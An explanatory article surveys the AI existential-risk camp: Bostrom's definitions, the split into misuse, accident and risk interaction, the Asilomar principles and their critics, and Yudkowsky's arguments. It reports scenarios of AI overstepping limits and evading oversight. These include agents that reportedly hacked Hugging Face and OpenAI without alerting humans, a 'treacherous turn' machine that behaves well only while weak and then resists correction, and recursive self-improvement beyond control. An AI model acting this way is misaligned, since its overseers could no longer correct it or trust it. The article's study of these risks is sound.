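# The existential-risk camp on AI: misuse, accidents and AI's effect on other dangers

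## What does the existential-risk camp claim about AI?

The existential-risk camp is a loose group of researchers, writers and company executives who think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, or some other loss from which humanity would never recover. They think the danger is serious enough that it should shape how people build and govern the technology. Its best-known members include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has warned about AI for two decades, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Members describe three ways AI could lead to disaster: people may deliberately use it to cause harm, an AI system may do enormous harm that nobody intended, or AI may worsen dangers that exist without it, such as nuclear war and engineered disease.

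### The machines in question

Much of the present argument concerns language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These models learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Engineers set up a neural network, a web of simple processing units loosely modelled on brain cells, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs improve. Nobody writes out the rules by which the model answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers therefore cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour.

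An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, while a chatbot only answers questions. An agent's mistakes are therefore actions, which leaves people less time to step in before the damage happens.

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term for AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. That is a much higher bar, since an AI that outperforms any single expert might still lose a contest with a well-organised government.

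### What makes a risk existential

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity ("endurable" if the victims can recover, "terminal" if they cannot). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

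Some terrible events do not meet that test. Bostrom counted a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from it, and he excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan on similar grounds. A collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never rebuild meets the test. A world government that no revolt could ever overthrow may also meet it, even if billions of people lived on under it. Bostrom groups these cases with extinction because he thinks the worst part of extinction is the loss of everything humanity could still have become, and permanent subjugation or ruin would cause the same loss.

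Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He saw a far larger difference between the two wars, because only the second would end human history.

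Bostrom also estimated the value of reducing existential risk. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10⁸, or 100 million, lives in expectation. Bostrom states but does not try to prove his assumptions that lives have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts the same whether or not the person exists yet. Anyone who rejects the last assumption can still fear extinction for the sake of people now alive, but loses the enormous multiplier that comes from counting future lives equally.

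Two refinements to the definition help with AI in particular. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that "human extinction" alone is not an adequate definition, because humanity must die out some day, if only when the universe runs down. The catastrophe would be dying out early, and Bostrom's 2013 wording does say "premature". The second refinement is that Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever its species, so machines that outlived us might qualify. Even then, a world run by machines pursuing worthless goals would be a catastrophe under the second half of his definition, because it would have lost its potential for *desirable* development, however intelligent its inhabitants were.

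"Risk" here depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because ignition had some probability given what was known then. In this sense, someone can call AI an existential risk without claiming that catastrophe is likely.

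Catastrophic risk is less severe than existential risk. It refers to very large harm, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could still recover. Definitions vary, however. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, requires only several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk.

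The distinction matters because societies tend to learn about safety from their disasters. Russell told the news agency AFP in September 2026, in an interview that ran in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, that it might take a "Chernobyl-scale disaster to get governments to act" on AI. People could learn from a catastrophe of that size, but extinction would leave no one to learn from it, which is why the camp wants precautions in place before the evidence is complete.

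### Misuse, accident and risk interaction

Misuse is harm that a person, group or state deliberately causes with the help of AI. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) introduce it with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with a toxic chemical, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. It did this without AI, and the existential-risk camp fears that a group with the same aim could one day get expert help from an AI system.

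An accident is harm from an AI system that neither its makers nor its users intended. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine has not broken down, but this still counts as an accident because the term covers misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people want from it, as well as ordinary malfunctions. The worst accidents involve loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down the system. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a much smaller case in 2026, in which swarms of its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human.

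Risk interaction means that AI raises or lowers the probability or severity of a danger that exists without it, such as nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Hendrycks and his co-authors tell the story to show how much has depended on luck, and they fear that automated warfare could escalate before any human can intervene.

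The three labels overlap. Russell suggested to AFP that an out-of-control AI might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or might trick people into nuclear war. Both scenarios count as accidents because no human wanted the harm, and as risk interactions because the AI would cause it through another danger.

### How others sort the same dangers

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official assessment. Governments started the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and makes no policy recommendations. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, belongs to the camp,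 but the report is not a statement of the camp's views. Its senior advisers included both Russell and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of the camp's outlook.

Bengio and colleagues use three categories. Malicious use takes in criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from plain unreliability to loss of control. Systemic risks follow from the widespread use of AI across society, and the two they examine are disruption of the labour market and damage to people's ability to make their own choices. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from highly capable models.)

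They report that experts disagree about loss of control. Some find even extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Loss of control would require a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and has been deployed with enough access to do harm. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement predates the disclosure about Hugging Face.

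Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, all then at the Center for AI Safety, divide the risks into four groups by cause. Malicious use is intentional. The "AI race" is structural: competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand them control, though this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidents, like the one that destroyed the Challenger space shuttle, and include the leak or theft of a dangerous model. "Rogue AIs" have an internal cause, since these systems escape control because of their own goals. Grey and Segerie have three main groups and add a list of "amplifiers" that make every risk worse.

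| Term used here | Bengio and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Accident | Malfunctions | Organisational risks; rogue AIs | Misalignment; accidents as an amplifier |
| Structural risk (from incentives and institutions) | Systemic risks, in part | AI race | Systemic risks; race dynamics as an amplifier |
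| Risk interaction | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category |

The last row is empty because these schemes sort risks mainly by how AI brings them about, whereas risk interaction is about which older dangers AI makes better or worse. An engineered pandemic that terrorists start with AI's help counts as misuse in all three schemes, but it is also a case of AI aggravating an existing biological threat. Structural risk is harder to classify because it fits neither misuse nor accident, and some researchers think the division fails because of it.

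### Who belongs to the camp, and where it splits

Most of those who warn about AI work in AI companies, universities or both, according to *Doomers and boosters*, an AFP guide published in The Standard in September 2026. Besides Yudkowsky and Bengio, the guide lists Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher; Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute; and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

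People in the existential-risk camp share a fairly small set of beliefs. They think that AI could come to exceed human abilities in every area, that nobody yet has a dependable way to control such a system, and that a failure to control it might be permanent. Many go further and expect, as Dan Williams (2026) describes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, that this feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. The basic worry does not depend on that timetable, because losing control of a superintelligence that arrived slowly would be just as permanent, and a terrorist could cause catastrophic harm with the help of a capable AI that fell short of superintelligence.

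The camp also disagrees about control with some people who share its expectations about speed. Amadori and colleagues distinguish an "extinction doctrine", in which humanity loses control of superintelligence, from a "dominance doctrine", in which the builders keep control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They admit that the boundary is not sharp. Amodei is one example, since they quote him repeatedly in their account of dominance, while AFP groups him with the doomers.

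Members of the camp disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, and that Hinton called this estimate "not unreasonable". Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain will refuse gambles that someone who thinks it is merely possible might accept.

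They also differ on whether accident or misuse comes first. Yudkowsky's argument is about what a sufficiently powerful AI would do, whoever built it. Russell shares the long-run concern, but he told AFP that his fears of extinction do not apply to current systems and that "in the next year or two" the greater risk is human misuse, such as an AI-enabled terror attack. His remark does not address which danger is larger in the long run.

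The most bitter disagreement is over whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. In 2026 the company dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei then called for a slower pace across the industry. Russell welcomed the proposal but said in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that slowing down is the wrong way to think about it, since a car heading for a cliff still goes over at 40 miles an hour. He wants developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe before release, as aircraft makers must.

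Outside the camp, accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen want faster development and little regulation. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the warnings overblown. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, and reject the idea that it is like a separate species. Other critics give priority to present harms and say that talk of extinction distracts from lost jobs and from machines that discriminate against minorities.

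## Where did the camp come from, and what did the Asilomar principles ask for?

In 1951, before artificial intelligence had a name, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, argued in a lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk, he wondered whether humans could keep such machines subservient by cutting the power at the right moments. He did not explain why a machine would do anything harmful.

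Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), argued in a 1960 essay in *Science* that a machine may work so fast that its owners cannot step in before it has finished, so they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. In one of his examples, generals might train a machine on a war game whose scoring leaves out something they care about, and the machine could then win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. This is an accident in the sense used here, because nobody is malicious and nothing has broken. It is also an early example of AI making nuclear war more dangerous.

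In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

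Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, introduced the concern about misuse. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired in 2000, he contrasted nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large facilities, with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which small groups might one day use for mass destruction with little more than knowledge. He warned that the products of these technologies might also copy themselves, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

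In the same year Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, but came to believe that it would not be benevolent by default. He turned the institute to the technical problem of building a benevolent one, which he thought people had to solve before any superintelligence existed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later organized the scattered arguments into a systematic case. It covered several routes to superintelligence, the reasons why an intelligent machine need not have good goals, and the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise. The book became a bestseller and brought the argument to readers well beyond Yudkowsky's small circle.

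Mainstream AI researchers joined the discussion in January 2015 at a conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and others had founded the year before. The conference's open letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and was mild enough that people who found talk of extinction far-fetched could sign it. Elon Musk then gave $10 million, which paid for 37 research projects.

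### The conference of January 2017

The institute held its second conference at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, the organisers chose the site because geneticists had met there to agree on rules for their own research.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, trace that earlier episode to 1972, when the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some researchers feared that such work, known as recombinant DNA research, might create new pathogens, though nobody knew exactly what the consequences would be (Michigan Public, 2025). In 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists to stop the work until they understood the hazards, and they did. In February 1975,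 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists spent four days at Asilomar working out how to resume it safely, using physical and biological barriers. The US National Institutes of Health wrote the resulting principles into its funding guidelines in 1976.

People worried about AI were interested in the 1975 meeting before 2017. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a study by Katja Grace that examined whether the meeting was as successful as people believed, and what it could teach about AI. The parallel is weaker than the choice of site suggests, because the biologists had a remedy, containment, and a public funder that could insist on it. As Blue and Hogan note, Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should lead such efforts, and that it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

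Companies were already prominent in AI by 2017. The guest list in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) has fewer than 160 names, including Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, LeCun of Facebook, and Musk. Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind spoke. Yudkowsky, Russell, Bostrom and Bengio also attended. So did Sam Altman, who had co-founded OpenAI with Musk, and Amodei, then a research scientist there, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017). The guests also included economists, philosophers, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and a campaigner from Human Rights Watch.

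A two-day workshop for the institute's grant recipients came first, with Yudkowsky and Amodei on a panel about what could go wrong with highly capable AI. The main conference ran from 6 to 8 January and gave most of its time to jobs, law, ethics and the prospects for human-level AI, with one afternoon on superintelligence. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) calls this arrangement shrewd, because guests could tell colleagues that they had come for the other topics. One speaker told of a postdoctoral researcher who had studied AI safety in secret for fear of his professor, then found out that the professor was secretly studying it too. The blogger thought the conference made the subject respectable and spread the impression that everyone agreed it was important, whether or not they did.

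The organisers drew up draft principles from published reports on AI and revised them after surveying the guests before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups debated the drafts, added new ones and sometimes wrote rival versions of the same principle, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version and kept only those that at least 90% supported. If all the guests answered, about 16 objectors could block a principle. Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex, who thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes", heard that people at some tables rolled their eyes at the exercise while people at others nearly came to blows.

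The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sorts the final 23 principles into research issues (1 to 5), ethics and values (6 to 18) and longer-term issues (19 to 23). The first group includes a call for rival teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The second covers privacy, the sharing of AI's economic benefits, human control over which decisions to delegate, and the alignment of highly autonomous systems with human values.

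More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The total later reached 5,720, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers. Among the signatories were Hassabis, Bengio, Russell, Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Jeff Dean, who led AI research at Google.

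### Principles 18 to 23

Principle 18 is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". These weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Armies use them on purpose, so the principle is mainly about misuse, but an arms race is also a structural risk, since each side may build weapons it would rather not have because the other side is building them. The principle does not rule out the weapons themselves. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the principles, was worried about "stupid AI" that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, which is a problem long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

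Under principle 19, "Capability caution", people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI will be able to do, because experts do not agree. The principle names no pathway, but it discourages people from assuming that machines must stay below human level, which would defeat the accident argument. It does not caution against assuming that AI has no upper limit. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed the principle but disliked this omission. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was close, and he was far more worried about lost jobs, or a terrorist programming an AI to kill, than about a machine deciding to kill by itself. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied in effect that cryptographers routinely plan for the worst case, and that people who prepare for very capable AI lose little if it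 never comes.

Under principle 20, advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". The principle applies to every pathway and to both good and bad outcomes.

Principle 21, the one that names existential risk, calls for efforts to reduce AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to "their expected impact". Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of an enormous disaster can justify as much effort as a likely but modest harm. Bostrom's calculation about future lives rests on the same reasoning. The principle applies equally to misuse, accidents and AI's effect on other dangers.

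Principle 22 deals with Good's scenario and with loss of control. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Whether an intelligence explosion was likely was an open question at Asilomar, where one workshop panel was titled "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?". The principle does not depend on the answer, since it would apply wherever a rapid increase was possible.

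Under Principle 23, on the common good, people should develop superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The danger here is that a government or company in control of a superintelligence would use it to dominate everyone else, which would be misuse on the largest scale. A superintelligence that escaped its makers would defeat this aim too, but principles 10 and 22 deal with that case more directly.

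None of the 23 principles mentions nuclear weapons or engineered biology. The omission of biology is odd, because biologists had once discussed new pathogens at the same site. Principle 21 is broad enough to cover both, but a reader could sign the whole list without thinking about an AI system that helps someone make a disease. A separate conference of more than 100 experts addressed both subjects at Asilomar in April 2026. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules that the conference's organisers adopted.

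### What became of the principles

The principles were not binding, as the Future of Life Institute admitted in August 2018 in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), while celebrating its biggest political success. Both houses of the California Legislature had passed a resolution of support, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), without a vote against. Its operative sentence only "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman behind the resolution, said it would help to reinforce the state's "competitive edge" in AI, which fits a little awkwardly with the principles' warning against racing. A near-identical resolution, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), passed the Assembly by 74 votes to none and then died in the Senate. According to the committee analysis, this second resolution did not speak specifically to the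 threat of extinction, although principle 21 explicitly mentions existential risks.

Critics found the wording too loose to guide anyone. Bill Hibbard, a scientist who writes about AI ethics, complained instead, within weeks, that the two transparency principles were too narrow because they covered only harm and court decisions. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) argued that the public needed to know what advanced systems were for and how they worked.

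Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) wrote the most thorough critique, *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, for the Federation of German Scientists, which grew out of a protest against nuclear arms. They agreed that AI could threaten humanity, but objected that the principles set no "red lines". Principle 21 requires only efforts, which can fail. They thought principle 22 suited its subject better than the others did, but complained that it allows the work to continue under safeguards and doesn't mention a possible ban. They also pointed out that the "widely shared ethical ideals" in principle 23 can conflict, since more than a billion people support a woman's right to abortion and more than a billion support the protection of the unborn.

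Bartosch and colleagues also disliked the voting rule. Requiring 90% agreement to adopt a restriction assumes that development may go ahead unless nearly everyone objects. Under the European Union's precautionary principle, they argued, it should take 90% agreement to develop the technology. The voting rule explains much of the principles' vagueness, because a text that Yudkowsky, LeCun and the research heads of several companies could all accept was unlikely to contain a prohibition.

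Blue and Hogan object to who attended. They see Asilomar as a way for wealthy technologists to write the rules for their own industry and to draw attention away from the harm AI already does to the harm it might do one day. Their complaint about industry is fair, given the guest list, but they overstate the case in places. They put attendance at over 1,000 and list Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, as absent. Conn's list includes both her and Kate Crawford, another such critic. Their objections also don't show that experts should have confined themselves to proven harms, since the hazards that brought the biologists to Asilomar were conjectural too.

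States have largely not followed Principle 18, which says that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Bartosch and colleagues reported in 2018 that the United States, Britain, Russia, China, Israel and South Korea were already developing such weapons. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute.

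Principle 22 is harder to judge because its drafters never defined "strict". AI companies now use their own models for a growing share of the research that produces the next models. People still supervise that work, so AI is not yet improving itself in the way Good imagined, but it is close enough for the principle to matter. The companies test and monitor their systems, but they largely choose their own safeguards and can loosen them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to halt development.

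### The public statements of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it quoted Asilomar principle 20 and complained that nobody was planning for AI with the care the principle called for. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Bengio, Russell, Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and the number of signatories eventually passed 31,000. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought its demands fell far short of what was needed.

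No laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company. In 1974 biologists had stopped their own experiments before meeting to discuss the rules, whereas this letter came six years after the AI meeting and asked competing companies to stop. Researchers who study AI's present harms also criticized the letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued, as Blue and Hogan recount, that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do and shift blame away from the companies that build them.

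On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter statement. In one sentence, the signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no pause, law or treaty, and did not say how AI might cause extinction. They listed pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of similar importance, not as disasters that AI might help cause. Because there was so little to disagree about, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Altman, Hassabis and Amodei) signed, as did Bengio and Hinton. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the risks. The signatures made it difficult to dismiss the fear of extinction as a concern held only by outsiders. Some critics saw them as advertising, since they implied that the companies' products were immensely powerful.

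In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". It did not ask anyone to stop building less capable AI. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did people with little else in common, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The institute has counted more than 106,000 signatures.

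Principle 23 set conditions on how people should develop superintelligence, but in 2025 many of its supporters wanted to forbid superintelligence until its builders could satisfy scientists and the public. Bartosch and colleagues had made a similar recommendation in 2018, that those who would build the technology should bear the burden of proof. Requiring public support also partly answers the complaint that experts had kept the decision to themselves. However, the 2025 statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough.

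## Why does Yudkowsky expect superhuman AI to kill everyone?

Yudkowsky has set out his case at length twice. He drafted the first version, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in 2006 as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom co-edited. In it, he treated safe superintelligence as a hard problem that researchers might solve if they started early. The second is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They expect any superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone on Earth, and they want all work towards superintelligence to stop.

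### Minds that need not resemble ours

People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. According to Yudkowsky (2006), this works because evolution has made humans so alike. If a complex trait needed ten genes, and each gene were present in half the population, only about one person in 1,024 would have the full set, so natural selection would have almost nothing to work on. Complex biological machinery, including that of emotion, must therefore be nearly universal within a species. An AI need not share any of it. Yudkowsky says two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia, because human minds make up only a tiny part of the range of possible minds.

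Yudkowsky thinks people anthropomorphise without noticing, expecting human traits in things that aren't human. Old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never considered why a giant insect would be attracted to a human. In a 1996 experiment that Yudkowsky cites, the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. People still described the computer as if it had human limits, though less so than people who heard the same stories about God.

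Yudkowsky uses the name "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a superintelligence will do something because it could. In his example, a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. The argument gives no reason why the machine would want to bake them. Pessimists make the same mistake when they argue that AI will wipe out humanity because it could, as do optimists who argue this way about curing diseases.

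The variety of possible minds means that nobody can take an AI's friendliness for granted, but it doesn't show that an AI would be hostile. It is also a poor guide to which minds people will build, since engineers don't pick designs at random. They try to make something useful, and they now train it on human writing. Yudkowsky therefore needs a further argument that people who try to build a friendly machine are likely to fail.

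### How well-meaning builders could miss

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of failure, though he admits the border between them is thin. In a philosophical failure, the builders try to make the wrong thing, so the machine would do harm even if it worked perfectly. His example is a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, sincerely expecting communism to make people happy. If that prediction is false, an AI whose goal was human happiness could notice the error and change course, but an AI whose goal was communism would carry on. Yudkowsky says the same of libertarianism or any other political system the programmer likes.

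In a technical failure, the builders choose a reasonable target but the system does not do what they think it does. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about the US Army, which wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it then classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers' test was sensible, but it missed the problem because the test photographs followed the same pattern as the training ones. Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand report and warns that the story may be apocryphal, although this kind of failure is real.

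He then applied this to a proposal by Bill Hibbard, the scientist who later wanted broader transparency rules in the Asilomar principles. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers could use what the machines learned as the basic values of more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained to tell smiles from frowns would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligence built to produce whatever the network classified as a smile might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

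While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so its makers would see exactly the behaviour they wanted. Once it was powerful enough to get smiles more easily by other means, its behaviour would change, and by then it might also be able to stop anyone from correcting it. Yudkowsky expects readers to object that such an intelligent machine would know this wasn't what its makers meant. He answers that the goal is part of the machine, not an instruction it receives and interprets, and that making it care about what people had meant would take further work.

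Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the example contradictory because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face, a distinction even simple networks can learn. He also said Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one primitive kind of network. By then he had replaced his 2001 proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness.

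In an email to Hibbard in June 2006, Yudkowsky replied that the problem applied generally to learning from examples and rewards, and that one could always appeal to some unspecified better algorithm. He later added that the machine would certainly see the difference between the two kinds of face. But more intelligence does not determine which of them its goal counts as a smile. If its goal is smiles, the machine will go on pursuing them even if it understands that smiles and happiness are different.

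Yudkowsky's argument is logically stronger than Hibbard's, because knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. But the example does not show that the failure is likely, and later developments support part of Hibbard's reply. Today's language models are good at interpreting what people mean by "happiness", so getting a machine to understand the concept is no longer the difficulty. The remaining dispute is whether that understanding would govern what a much more powerful system did.

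### The intelligence explosion

If an AI's goal fails only once the AI is powerful, the danger is smaller when it gains power slowly. Yudkowsky expected it to gain power fast, through I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI. Humans also learn and invent tools, but they have never redesigned the brains they invent with.

He compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942 by stacking graphite and uranium. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The physicists used the letter k for the average number of neutrons from each split that caused another. On 2 December, Fermi had the last control rod, which absorbed neutrons, pulled out in stages. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off. Then he ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the radiation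 kept climbing. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily for weeks, but the reactor behaved quite differently once k passed 1.

Now suppose that each improvement to an AI leads to k further improvements on average, and that each of those leads to k more. Counting the first, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

which equals 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1. If k is 0.9994, the total is 1/0.0006, or about 1,667 improvements, and then progress stops until somebody gives it another push. If k is 1.0006, each round is slightly bigger than the one before and the total has no limit. Yudkowsky chose these two values to show how small a difference could separate a process that dies out from one that doesn't.

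A process without a limit can still be slow. With k at 1.0006, the number of improvements per round takes about 1,155 rounds to double. That is 19 minutes if a round lasts a second, and more than three years if it lasts a day. Yudkowsky expects short rounds. Physicists took years to build the pile, but once it was running it worked at the speed of nuclear reactions, and he thinks a self-improving AI would likewise work at the speed of its transistors. This argument is more convincing for thinking than for research that has to wait for new chips or a long training run. The value of k may also fall over time, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

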